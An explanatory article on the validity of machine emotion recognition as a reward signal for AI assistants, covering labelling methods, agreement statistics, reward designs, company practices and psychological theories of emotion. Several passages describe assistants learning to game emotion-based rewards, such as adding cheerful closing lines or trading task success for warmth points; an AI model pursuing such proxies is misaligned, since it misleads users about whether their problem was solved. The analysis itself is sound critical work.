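# How valid is machine emotion recognition as a training signal for AI assistants?

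## How emotion labels are made and how they enter an assistant's training

Emotion recognition is the use of software to infer a person's emotional state from their writing, voice or facial expressions. Any program that does this is an emotion recogniser, including a general-purpose language model prompted to name a user's mood. The program outputs a label such as "angry" or a score such as 0.8.

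AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models. Their developers train them first on very large amounts of text, then on examples of good replies, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, the reply is given a numerical score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward replies more likely. Rewards can come from human ratings, but these are slow and expensive to collect. Ordinary conversations are full of reactions that cost nothing to collect, such as thanks, swearing, or a sigh on a voice call. So some developers and researchers have based rewards on emotion labels, or on emotion scores from simulated users, which are language models playing the user.

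Training on emotion labels can improve an assistant only if the recogniser identifies the user's emotion correctly and that emotion is a good measure of the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may well be upset by an accurate but unwelcome answer. A recogniser that detects the upset perfectly will still give that answer a low score.

### One message, from feeling to reward

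*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. In one, a user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop that sells Apple Watches. ChatGPT wrote a blurb that opened with "Timekeepers of Innovation", and the user replied only "SHORTER".

Felt emotion is what the person experiences. The user marked the blurb as dissatisfying, which is some evidence of it here. Expressed emotion is what the person's words, voice or face convey, intended or not, and very little of the feeling got into this message. It contains no complaint and no emotional word, and the capitals are weak evidence because the user had typed the original request in capitals too. The error at this step is loss, since no reader, human or machine, can recover a feeling that left no trace. Saito and colleagues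 tried to measure how much survives by scoring several models on a scale where guessing earns 17.8%, the share of messages that followed a dissatisfying reply. The best model that saw only the user's message reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, reached about 26%. The dataset is small (824 messages from 107 conversations), but the results point to a weak signal.

Next an observer reads the message and picks a label for the perceived emotion, which is what the observer takes the person to feel. This is an observer label, whereas a self-report label comes from the person who wrote the message. A rater who sees only "SHORTER" might choose "annoyed" because of the capitals or "neutral" because it is an instruction. Raters bring their own habits, often lack the rest of the conversation, and have to choose from a list that someone else wrote.

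A developer then trains a recogniser on many thousands of such labels. The recogniser learns to predict the raters' verdicts, so it reproduces their mistakes along with their insight, and it will use any cue that predicts those verdicts, including capitals. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) raises the question of whether the model captures the author's emotion or a third party's perception of it. Recognisers also make mistakes of their own. In another of the ChatGPT conversations, a user who was not dissatisfied followed an explanation of a search function with a bare line of code. GPT-based models given both the explanation and the code classified the user as dissatisfied, probably because the topic changed abruptly.

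To turn the recogniser's output into a reward, the developer has to decide what the emotion was about and what reward it should produce. This is easy in the "SHORTER" example, because the blurb was too long and a low reward for it would be fair. But a user who types "this sucks" at a coding assistant may mean the assistant's last edit, somebody else's software library, or their afternoon in general. The reward can therefore be wrong because the emotion is attributed to the wrong cause. It can also be wrong when the emotion and its cause are both read correctly, as in the case of the unwelcome medical answer.

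In the last step, training changes the assistant. If the recogniser misreads messages at the same rate whatever the assistant wrote, the errors average out over many conversations and mostly just slow training down. Errors that depend on the reply do more harm because they don't average out. Suppose that replies with a cheerful closing line draw a polite "thanks!" whether or not they solved the problem, and that the recogniser scores "thanks!" as happiness. Training will then produce more cheerful closing lines. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models, makes the general point that the gap between a stand-in measure and what people actually want widens once a model is trained to score well on the measure.

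The losses at each stage of the chain also compound. In a hypothetical example, expression correlates 0.6 with feeling, the raters' labels correlate 0.7 with expression, and the recogniser's output correlates 0.8 with the labels. If each stage depends only on the one before it and the relations are linear, the correlations multiply, and the recogniser's output correlates about 0.34 with feeling (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.8, although it measures agreement with the labels rather than with feeling.

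### Where the labels come from

Emotion datasets differ in how the emotion came about and in who put a name to it.

The simplest way to make emotion labels is to have people act. For *EmoTale* (2025), a Danish speech collection, researchers asked 18 people to speak in chosen emotions and used the requested emotion as the correct label for each recording. This gives clean data with known labels, but a label of "anger" means only that the speaker intended to convey anger, whether or not they felt it.

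Researchers can instead try to induce real emotions. *MuSE*, a speech collection that *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) contrasts with acted ones, holds monologues by 28 college students in response to emotional material, some recorded under stress. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) led 179 participants to believe they were chatting with a customer-service bot. The replies actually came from a student worker instructed to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative end. Observers later rated the participants' messages, and by those ratings only 51.3% of the conversations with a negative target ended negatively. Using the intended mood as the label would therefore have mislabelled about half of these conversations.

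In most large datasets, observers supply the emotion labels. *MSP-Podcast*, a standard collection for speech, consists of clips from real podcasts. According to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), release 1.11 has 151,654 clips and an average of 6.7 raters per clip. A majority vote sets the categories, and the raters' scores are averaged. *GoEmotions*, the nearest equivalent for text, uses Reddit comments. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), three to five people label each comment, and two more join if no two of them agree on any emotion. Voting discards minority readings, some of which were reasonable, so a comment that split the raters three to two ends up looking the same as one on which all five agreed. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) argues that differences in perception are not merely noise and that a recogniser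 ought to use them.

Self-reports come closest to felt emotion, but they are scarce. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, knew of only two audio datasets in which speakers rated their own emotions on scales. The timing of the report also matters. Speakers in *MuSE* rated themselves straight after each monologue. Speakers in *IEMOCAP*, a set of acted conversations, did so later while watching their own recordings, which puts them partly in the position of an observer. Whether even a prompt, honest report settles what someone felt depends on what an emotion is, which theorists dispute.

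Emotion labels can be categories, such as anger, joy or confusion, or scales that place a state along a dimension, usually valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) or activation (how calm or excited it is, also called arousal). Labat and colleagues had their raters use both, with eleven emotion options plus "neutral" and five-point scales for valence, arousal and dominance. Both formats lose information. Valence and activation barely separate fear from anger, because both are unpleasant and agitated, but a frightened customer and an angry one need different replies. Anyone using categories must also decide how many to have, and the number varies widely. Hume AI, a company that sells measurement of emotional expression, has a voice tool that draws on 415 expression names, according to its *Expression Measurement API*. *SHALA-LLM* merges the 27 emotions of *GoEmotions* into six.

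Valence is already a number, so it can serve directly as a training reward, but with emotion categories someone must first assign a reward value to each category. The most common emotion in the customer-service chats was "desire", in 18.5% of messages, and it is not obvious whether an assistant should gain or lose points when a customer expresses it.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but wrong, and emotion labels can be too.

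Suppose ten customers finish a support chat, and five of them write some form of "thanks." Two raters both label those five as grateful and the rest as not grateful, so they agree on all ten. The customers then say what they felt. Two of the five who wrote thanks were grateful, and so were two of the five who didn't. Since gratitude was equally common in both groups, the labels carry no information about who was grateful, even though the raters agreed perfectly.

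Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement on categories, makes the contrast exact. It takes the observed share of agreement, p_o, and corrects for the share that chance would produce, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The two raters agree on every case, so p_o is 1 and kappa is 1. Each rater's labels match the customers' in five cases out of ten. The agreement expected by chance is also half (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5), so kappa is 0.

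Labat and colleagues had three observers label 838 messages from customer-service chats that the participants had also labelled themselves. The observers agreed closely on gratitude, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.96, which is very high for emotion labelling. But of the messages that a participant or an observer marked as grateful, both marked only 28%, and the observer alone marked 56%. Across all the emotions, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.61 among the observers and 0.21 between observers and participants. The participants had no training in the labels and were playing customers in assigned scenarios, so some of the gap may come from carelessness or a different understanding of the labels. The most likely reason for the rest is that people write "thank you" out of politeness and observers label the words.

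The observers' label is excellent for *expresses thanks* but fails for *feels grateful*. A label's validity depends on what it is taken to mean, so the same dataset can be sound for one purpose and misleading for another.

*EmoTale* treats a kappa above 0.7 as good. It gives kappas for only the first two of its three raters, who scored 0.71 with each other and 0.75 and 0.85 against the emotion the speaker was supposed to act. In the customer-service chats, kappa was a middling 0.55 for anger and 0.07 for relief, which is hardly better than chance.

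Tests of recognisers more often report F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. For anger, precision is the share of flagged messages that are angry, and recall is the share of angry messages that the recogniser flags. Suppose 20 messages in 100 are angry, and a recogniser flags 25 and gets 15 of them right. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.67, a middling value. An F1 above 0.9 means there are few errors of either kind. A program can get a low score without recognising anything, since flagging all 100 messages gives an F1 of 0.33.

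For scales the standard measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. Ordinary correlation asks only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. CCC also takes off marks when one set runs higher than the other or spreads more widely:

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

where ρ is the ordinary correlation, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets and μ₁ and μ₂ their means. If a recogniser tracks people's ratings perfectly but sits two standard deviations too high, ρ is 1 and CCC is 0.33. El-Tawil and colleagues supply real values across the range, all for observers' ratings against speakers' own. In *MuSE*, CCC was −0.04 for activation, meaning no agreement, and 0.30 for valence, which they call moderate. In *IEMOCAP*, with its acted scenes and later self-reports, it was 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence, and 0.78 is high for this kind of comparison.

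All three measures compare one set of labels with another, so interpreting an F1 or a CCC on a product page requires knowing who supplied the labels the system was compared against. Those labels usually come from observers.

### What developers do with the labels

The simplest way to use emotion labels in training is to filter conversations, training the assistant only on those in which the user's next message was labeled happy. A similar approach is to train a separate scoring model. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) did this with a chatbot's past conversations. It used the sentiment or joy in the human's next message to label the quality of the bot's previous one, along with cruder signals such as whether the human replied at all. The paper describes these signals as coarse proxies.

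An emotion score can also be the reward itself. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user keeps an emotion score between 0 and 100 and updates it after every reply. The reward for the conversation is the final score divided by 100. *RLVER* describes these rewards as verifiable and the scores as deterministic. Those terms concern reliability, and a repeatable score can still lack validity if a person in the same conversation would have felt differently.

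The emotion score can also adjust a reward that comes mainly from something else, such as whether the assistant completed a booking. The obvious way is a weighted sum, R = T + wE, where T is the task score, E is the emotion score and w is the weight on emotion. A gain on one score can then offset a loss on the other. With w at 0.5, an assistant that loses 0.2 on the task and gains 0.5 on emotion increases its total reward by 0.05. Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt*, a company post from July 2026, warns that a model should not earn warmth points by abandoning the task, or task points by steamrolling an upset customer.

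Developers can also use emotion labels only to evaluate finished models, not to train them, and people often do the rating. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) presents a benchmark from Hume AI that covers more than 40 voice models and is based on over a million human ratings. Automatic judges agreed most with trained raters on questions with clear answers, such as pronunciation. They agreed less on more subjective questions, and sometimes seemed to infer the emotion from the text instead of the sound.

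The remaining use is monitoring, where a company counts signs of emotion to see how a product is doing. *TRACE* (2026), a system that searches conversation logs for failures, looks for eight signs of dissatisfaction, including expressed frustration. It gives each sign a confidence between 0 and 1, multiplies that by a fixed weight, and analyzes the session further if the highest product reaches 0.7. A user's correction of the assistant has a weight of 1.0, while sentiment has a weight of 0.5, so frustration alone can never trigger further analysis, which seems sensible.

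### Two companies, and what is public

Hume AI is the clearest case of a company that says it turns emotion labels into a training signal. In a July 2026 post, it says it has built a reward signal for reinforcement learning on a corpus of human-labelled expression data, and it invites developers of voice models to get in touch. The post is marketing, and the company names no customers and reports no results in it.

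Hume AI has been fairly careful about what its labels mean. Its paper *The Science of What a Voice Reveals* says that what listeners perceive defines emotional meaning, which makes perceived emotion the standard of truth. *About the Science*, the documentation for its earlier tools, adds that users should not treat the outputs as "direct inferences of emotional experience". This caution is hard to reconcile with how the company introduced its voice assistant in 2024. The Decoder reported that the assistant would optimise its responses "for happiness and satisfaction", and quoted Alan Cowen, then chief executive, on AI that learns from "proxies of human happiness". That pitch would be justified only if listeners' impressions of a voice were a good proxy for happiness, and they can be a poor one even when they are an excellent measure of how the voice sounds.

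Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, uses a very simple form of emotion detection. On 31 March 2026, the developer Alex Kim examined source code that Anthropic had published by accident, which included a detector for frustrated users (Kim, 2026, *The Claude Code Source Leak*). According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the detector uses text patterns rather than AI to flag profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating", and appears to log that the user was negative. Such a detector would miss "SHORTER" but flag a programmer cheerfully swearing at a bug.

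Kim told the magazine that the signal does not change the model's behaviour and is "just a product health metric", a way to see whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next. A crude detector may be good enough for that, since an error rate that stays constant cancels out when releases are compared. But Kim is an outside developer who read the code for a command-line tool, and such code cannot show what a company later does with its logs. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warned in the same article that a signal collected for one purpose can be used for others.

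The developers of the leading assistants have mostly not made public whether they use emotion labels in training, or which labels they use and how much weight they give them. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) relays a Wired report that Cowen and several engineers were moving to Google DeepMind under a licensing deal. This indicates interest in their expertise but doesn't show how Google trains its models.

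*The Verification Horizon* is the closest thing to a full disclosure by a major developer. The Qwen team used a language model to label users' replies to a coding assistant as positive or negative, trained on those labels, and reported gains on five internal benchmarks. The largest gain the paper highlights is 13.3 percentage points. However, the labels record whether users approved of the work rather than their emotion. A user who calmly writes that the function still returns the wrong value is giving a negative evaluation without expressing any emotion, and an emotion recogniser would probably label the message neutral.

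## What theories of emotion imply for reading it from outside

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what an emotion is, and the answer affects what a program could detect from outside. If anger is a built-in state with its own signal, there is something definite to detect. But if people use the word "anger" for many different states, which they show in many different ways, a program's label can be right only relative to how somebody uses the word.

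Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula, and the new formula returns the same error. The user types "great, thanks" while smiling at a colleague. A recogniser that reads the text and the webcam feed outputs "happy, 0.8", and the assistant gets a high reward for a formula that doesn't work.

### The inference from a smile to a feeling

People make the recogniser's inference all the time, usually without noticing. Written out for smiling and happiness, it has five premises:

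1. Happiness is a definite kind of state, which a person can be in or not.
2. Happy people usually smile.
3. People who aren't happy seldom smile.
4. Both patterns hold for people like this user in situations like this one.
5. This user is smiling.

The conclusion is that the user is probably happy. The same argument applies to "great, thanks" if typing those words takes the place of smiling.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on faces, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call inferring an emotion from an expression a reverse inference, because it runs from a visible effect back to a presumed cause. They set four criteria for it. Reliability here is how often the expression appears when the emotion is present, whereas in work on labels the word usually means agreement between raters. Specificity is how rarely the expression appears when the emotion is absent.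 Generalisability is whether both results hold outside the laboratory and across different people and cultures. Validity is whether the expression justifies a conclusion about the person's emotional state. This is the hardest to test, because it requires an independent way of establishing what the person feels.

Barrett and colleagues count reliability and specificity rates of 70% to 90% as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They recommend calling a facial movement a smile or a scowl, rather than an expression of happiness or anger, unless it does well on all four of their criteria.

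Even strong rates don't guarantee a safe conclusion, because the conclusion also depends on how common the emotion was to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

P(happy | smile) = P(smile | happy) × P(happy) / [P(smile | happy) × P(happy) + P(smile | not happy) × P(not happy)]

Take a hypothetical group in which 80% of happy users smile and 20% of the others do. Reliability and specificity are then both 80%, which is in the strong range. If half of all users are happy, a smiling user has an 80% chance of being happy. But if the answer has just failed and only 10% of users are happy, that chance falls to 31% (0.08 / 0.26). A recogniser that does not account for the failure will still report 80%. This error is a particular problem for training because failed answers are the ones that most need a low reward.

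### Basic emotions

Basic-emotion theory, whose best-known advocate is the psychologist Paul Ekman, is the theory most favourable to emotion recognition. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), Ekman proposed that emotions evolved because they helped our ancestors deal with fundamental tasks of life. On his account, each emotion has its own signal, physiology and kind of triggering event. It starts quickly, passes quickly and arises unbidden, and its various responses occur together. The classic six are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, though Ekman's website, Paul Ekman Group, now lists seven. Ekman acknowledged that the article went beyond what anyone had established at the time.

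Basic-emotion theorists accept that unhappy people smile, and they have two main explanations. One is what Ekman (1993) calls display rules, a culture's norms about who may show which emotion, to whom and when. A rule might require a smile in company, and the smile then hides the expression that would otherwise have appeared. The other explanation is that there are several types of smile. Ekman (1999), in *Facial expressions*, argues that only one type, the Duchenne smile, goes with actual enjoyment. In a Duchenne smile, the corners of the mouth turn up and the muscle around the eye contracts, raising the cheek.

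If Ekman is right, the spreadsheet case has one correct label, which is the emotion the failed formula triggered, whether or not it showed on the user's face. A recogniser could detect that emotion from the muscles around the eyes and from facial movements made before the user masked it out of politeness. "Happy" would then be an ordinary measurement error, and better cameras and models should reduce such errors.

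Critics doubt both explanations. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, cite research in which people easily produced Duchenne smiles on request, and in which such smiles were frequent in highly scripted social encounters. In the exchange published by Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues (2015) as *Debate*, the psychologist James Russell accepts that display rules exist, but objects that theorists who invoke them only after a predicted expression fails to appear make their theories immune to evidence. A developer would make the same mistake by attributing every mismatch between a recogniser and a user to the user hiding their feelings, because no result could then show that the recogniser was wrong.

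Later defenders of the theory have given up much of the original claim. Keltner and Cordaro (2015), in *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, write of "probabilistic associations" between emotions and expressions, and deny that a specific set of facial movements or vocal cues matches every experience of an emotion. In a study they describe, people in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States heard descriptions of 22 emotional situations and expressed each emotion without words. Some patterns of behaviour appeared in all five countries, and others, known as accents, appeared in only one. Keltner, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expression*, extend the list to more than 20 emotions and look for their signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch as well as the face. Sympathy, for example, comes across well in touch and the voice but less well in the face.

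In the 2015 exchange, Keltner and Cordaro put the correlations between the predicted facial movements and people's own reports of emotion at roughly 0.25 to 0.40. Squared, these correlations mean that the two share only 6% to 16% of their variation. Keltner and Cordaro attribute some of the weakness to method, since reports often come late and laboratories rarely provoke real fear or anger. They also expect several channels of expression together to do better than the face alone. This is plausible, though they admit that hardly anyone had studied how the channels combine when people express emotion.

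The modern version therefore still treats happiness as a definite state, but weakens "happy people usually smile" to "happy people smile more than they otherwise would". The correct label is still the emotion the person is in. A recogniser could give a probability, based on several channels over several seconds. In the spreadsheet case, it would need the user's tone of voice and gaze direction, which was towards the colleague and away from the screen. Critics can also overstate their case here. In a commentary on the review by Barrett and colleagues, Jessica Tracy and co-authors replied that most scientists regard facial expressions as meaningful even without a one-to-one match to six emotions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

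Scarantino and Griffiths (2011), in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, argue that everyday categories such as "anger" don't correspond to biologically basic emotions, although some forms of anger are basic. A flash of temper at an error message might be one of these forms, but a month of resentment about subscription prices probably isn't. A recogniser trained with a single "anger" label would group the two together, even if basic-emotion theory were true.

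### Constructed emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion rejects the first premise as most people understand it. Barrett holds that happiness has no dedicated brain circuit and no set of features common to all its instances. The brain uses concepts learned from experience and culture to make sense of what is happening in the body and the surroundings, and it constructs an episode of anger using the concept of anger. The features that episodes of anger share can change from one situation to the next.

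Expressions of the same emotion should then vary. Barrett and colleagues explain that someone whose anger is aimed at overcoming an obstacle may do better to scowl in one situation and to smile or laugh in another. Ekman would treat the smile as covering up an angry face, while for Barrett it can be an expression of the anger itself. So the user who smiled ruefully at a colleague may have been expressing annoyance the way they do in company, rather than feeling happy or hiding anything.

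On this theory, a recogniser can measure movements and words. With enough information about a particular person and their situation, it might also learn to predict what that person would call their state, but it can't do this from the face alone. Barrett and co-authors similarly say in Neuroscience News' *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science* that commercial software may detect facial movements but not what they mean psychologically.

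The person's own categorisation is the natural candidate for a correct label, so self-report labels are the best available standard. They are a strange standard, though, because two people in much the same bodily state might categorise it differently, one as "annoyed" and the other as "amused", and both would be right. If the user never categorised the moment at all, there is arguably no correct emotion category for a recogniser to find.

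### Expressions as messages to other people

The psychologist Alan Fridlund developed the behavioural ecology view in the early 1990s, drawing on research on animal signals. An animal that kept revealing its inner states when doing so harmed it would not survive long, so biologists came to see displays as ways of influencing others. Fridlund applied the same reasoning to human faces. In the version that Patterson and colleagues set out, a smile influences the other person to play or affiliate, a scowl to submit, and a pout to give help or comfort. The meaning of a display is conditional, so a threatening face means that an attack may follow if the other side doesn't change its behaviour.

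This view fits the spreadsheet case very well. The user smiled at a colleague, perhaps to invite the colleague to share the joke, and the assistant wasn't the audience. People alone at a computer can still make expressions under this view. Patterson and colleagues treat solitary expressions as implicitly social, and one of their examples is people cursing computers that won't work properly.

Fridlund rejects the premises that link smiling to happiness. In the exchange with Cordaro and colleagues, he also doubts that anyone can test them, because he knows of no scientific method for confirming when happiness is present or absent. *Spontaneous facial expressivity predicts real-world social network size and richness* adopts the assumptions of his view but leaves open that faces can convey emotion too.

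A recogniser based on this view would be designed to identify the social move and predict what comes next. A correct label might be "inviting the colleague to laugh" for the smile and "closing the exchange" for the message. Someone can check these labels by seeing whether the colleague laughs, and whether the user drops the problem or pastes the formula in again. But the labels depend on who the audience was, and a chat log doesn't record whether a colleague was at the next desk.

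Keltner and Cordaro replied that intentions and feelings usually occur together, so a signal of one is also evidence of the other. I think the two camps' practical advice differs mainly on this point.

If people's intentions usually match their feelings, a system that recognises intentions also recognises feelings. Politeness is the obvious exception, since a polite user can intend to be friendly without feeling pleased, and users are often polite to assistants.

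Patterson and colleagues also note that many facial displays are comments on something outside the person. A friend who smiles when asked about a movie is telling you what they thought of it. Such a comment could be more useful for training than a sign of feeling, because a developer wants to know what the user thought of the answer.

### Appraisals

Appraisal theorists come closer still to what a developer wants. They hold that emotions arise from a person's evaluations of an event, such as whether it is unexpected and whether it helps or blocks the person's goals. In *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) argue that particular evaluations directly produce particular elements of a facial expression, so the face changes as the person makes each evaluation. On their account, observers first infer these evaluations from the face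 and then choose a word such as "angry".

Scherer and colleagues thus replace the link between happiness and smiling with many smaller links between evaluations and movements. A recogniser could in principle measure the evaluations, and a correct label would be a profile of them, such as *expected a working formula, didn't get one, still needs one*. In the spreadsheet case, the useful evidence may have disappeared before the user smiled. Their brow might have dropped for half a second when the error reappeared, and a snapshot taken during "great, thanks" would miss it.

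But the smaller links may be no more specific than the large ones. A lowered brow can also mean concentration. Russell, who likewise prefers to study the components of emotion separately, gives the example of a woman who meets a bear. Her heart races, she feels afraid, she looks around for an escape route and her eyes widen. Russell guesses that looking around widens her eyes. If so, a person searching a room without fear would make the same face, and a frightened person who wasn't searching would not.

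### Semantic space theory

Alan Cowen, the former chief executive of Hume AI, and Dacher Keltner developed semantic space theory from large collections of people's judgements. According to a summary in Hume AI's list of publications, the theory holds that emotions blend into one another without sharp boundaries, contrary to basic-emotion theory. It also holds that describing emotions takes more than 20 distinct kinds, whereas constructionist accounts reduce them to a few dimensions such as valence and activation. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports 28 dimensions of facial expression, of which 21 were especially similar in meaning across cultures. They include "disappointment", "contemplation/doubt" and "satisfaction/contentment".

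A recogniser built on this theory outputs a position in the space instead of a single word. For the spreadsheet user, that might be some amusement, some disappointment and a little tiredness, which is more believable than "happy". The correct label is the true position in the space. Unless people rated their own reactions, that position describes the emotion observers perceived, as with any observer label.

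Researchers also disagree about the number of dimensions. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes how Cowen and Keltner started with 34 emotion categories, used keywords for those categories to find 2,185 short videos, and asked viewers which of the 34 they felt. Barrett and colleagues have objected that the statistical method tends to recover the categories the researchers put in. Other methods have given very different numbers. A product's long list of emotion outputs is therefore weak evidence that it can distinguish that many emotions.

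Some of the theoretical dispute matters less here than it seems. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, conclude that basic-emotion theories are mainly about how emotions evolved, while the theory of constructed emotion is more about what causes them. Even if happiness has a long evolutionary history, smiling could be a poor guide to it. Experiments are needed to find out how often people smile when they are happy and how often they smile when they aren't.

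### What changes when the evidence is text

Most of these arguments are about faces, but most assistants see only text. Some of the criticisms don't apply to text, because people can write down what they feel. Patterson and colleagues point out that people can use language to make claims that are true or false, and that language has words with fairly stable meanings and rules for combining them. Facial movements have none of these features. If you ask a friend about the weather and she scowls, the weather may be bad, she may think the question is silly, or she may still be upset about yesterday's argument. A user who types "I'm annoyed, it's still giving the same error" has named both the feeling and its cause.

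The evidence against universal facial expressions doesn't bear on a sentence like "I'm angry", which would mean the same thing even if people made a hundred different faces in anger. Anyone who cites Barrett and colleagues' review to dismiss text recognisers in general is applying its evidence too broadly.

But the evidence *for* basic emotions doesn't carry over to text either. Ekman's case for trusting expressions rests heavily on their being automatic, whereas typing is deliberate, and a user can delete a sentence before sending it. *Emotion detection of social data*, a comparison of commercial services, lists Ekman's theory among three models commonly used in the field. *Can LLMs improve the accuracy of behavior prediction for personnel* uses it to explain why annotators gave only one emotion word per annotation, a limit that also reduced the training data needed. Using one word per message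 is convenient for the developer, but it forces a choice between the politeness, the irony and the disappointment in "great, thanks".

The specificity problem applies fully to text. Pleased, polite and sarcastic users all type "great, thanks", and in the customer-service chats that Labat and colleagues studied, observers often saw gratitude where the writer reported none. Reliability is also a problem, because many annoyed users never say so and just type the next instruction, like the user who wrote "SHORTER". Politeness norms differ between languages and workplaces, so a recogniser that works in one may fail in another. The behavioural ecology view arguably suits text even better than faces, because a message always has an addressee and usually a purpose. For example, a user might write "I'm furious" mainly to make the assistant try harder.

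A user's explicit statement of feeling is good evidence of emotion, but how good depends on the theory of emotion. For Ekman, it is a fallible report of something that happened in the person. For Barrett, naming the state can be part of what makes it that emotion. Fridlund would give more weight to what the user does next. Patterson and colleagues call people "wretched witnesses" to how they use their own faces, but this is a weak argument against self-reports of feeling, because people can misjudge their expressions and still know how they feel.

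"Great, thanks" is literally a favourable verdict on the answer, not a statement of feeling, and only the failed formula shows that the user can't mean it literally. A recogniser given only the last message can't detect this. One given the whole conversation can lower its estimate, as in the calculation with Bayes' rule, but that change comes mostly from the failure, which the developer could have scored directly.

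## Experiments that record expression while people feel an emotion

Researchers can make people happy, film them and count their smiles. They also need to count the smiles of people who aren't happy, but most published experiments report only the count for happy people.

### How the experiments work

In the typical experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, a participant watches a film clip or looks at a photograph that the researchers expect to provoke a particular emotion, such as disgust. A camera records the participant's face. The participant also rates how strongly they felt disgust and other emotions, so the researchers can check whether the clip or photograph had the expected effect. Some researchers instead film people outside the laboratory when they are likely to feel an emotion, such as just after they win a judo match.

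Trained coders then go through the recording with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which numbers each visible facial movement. A lowered brow is 4, for example, and a raised lip corner is 12. Coders record the movements without judging which emotion they express. The researchers then check whether the movements match the expression that basic-emotion theory predicts. For anger, this is a scowl with a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips. Software codes faster than people, but it has performed poorly outside the laboratory. In a 2017 contest between 38 programs, accuracy on everyday images was below 83% and F1 was below 0.65.

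Emotions are harder to measure than facial expressions. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure that reliably identifies a particular emotion. When people are angry, for instance, their skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore rely on participants' own ratings, observers' judgements, or assumptions about what causes an emotion, such as that snakes frighten people. Random errors in any of these make the link between facial expression and emotion look weaker than it is.

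### How often the predicted face appears

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the experiments on happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. In studies that looked for the complete predicted expression, people showed it in an average of 13% of emotional episodes. When partial expressions were also counted, such as a lowered brow without the tightened lips, the average rose to 23%. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the predicted expression averaged 0.30. Overall, the link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

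Barrett and colleagues used an earlier version of this work, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 people and gave almost the same averages (0.22 for co-occurrence, with partial expressions included, and 0.31 for correlation). Results varied widely between emotions, from 0.11 to 0.35 for co-occurrence and from 0.06 to 0.45 for correlation, so a recogniser that relied on these expressions could be passable for one emotion and useless for another.

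People's faces match the predicted expressions better when they pose an emotion than when they feel it. Barrett and colleagues review two studies in which students from seven countries posed the faces they thought they made for named emotions. The match was moderate to strong for anger, fear and surprise, but weak for disgust and sadness. Surprise is therefore among the best-matched emotions when people pose it and the worst when they feel it, while the reverse is true of disgust. The most likely explanation is that poses show what people believe an emotion looks like, so a recogniser trained on posed faces would learn those beliefs.

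*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a comment on the meta-analysis, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data, noting that the association is as much as 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. This is good evidence that faces carry some information about feelings. The two sides largely agree on the size of the correlation, since 0.30 falls within the range that Keltner and Cordaro had already given. But a correlation of that size can be large by the standards of a research field and still be far too small for labelling individual users.

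The comment also objects that the main analyses left out two groups of studies that would have raised the averages. Some of these studies followed the same person through several emotions. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in how expressive they are, so stronger links between emotion and expression are plausible. A recogniser can benefit from this only if it has collected data on the same user for a while, and it usually starts with none.

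The other studies omitted from the main analysis of happiness measured amusement. Amused people often laugh or smile, so a stronger link is plausible here too. That link would help a developer who wants to know whether a joke worked, but it would help much less with detecting satisfaction, because people also laugh at absurdly wrong answers. Raised cheeks are not conclusive evidence of satisfaction either. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* re-examined the literature on Duchenne smiles, the cheek-raising kind supposed to mark real enjoyment, and found no empirical article that clearly showed them to be signs of felt pleasure alone.

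### Weak, hidden and uncoded expressions

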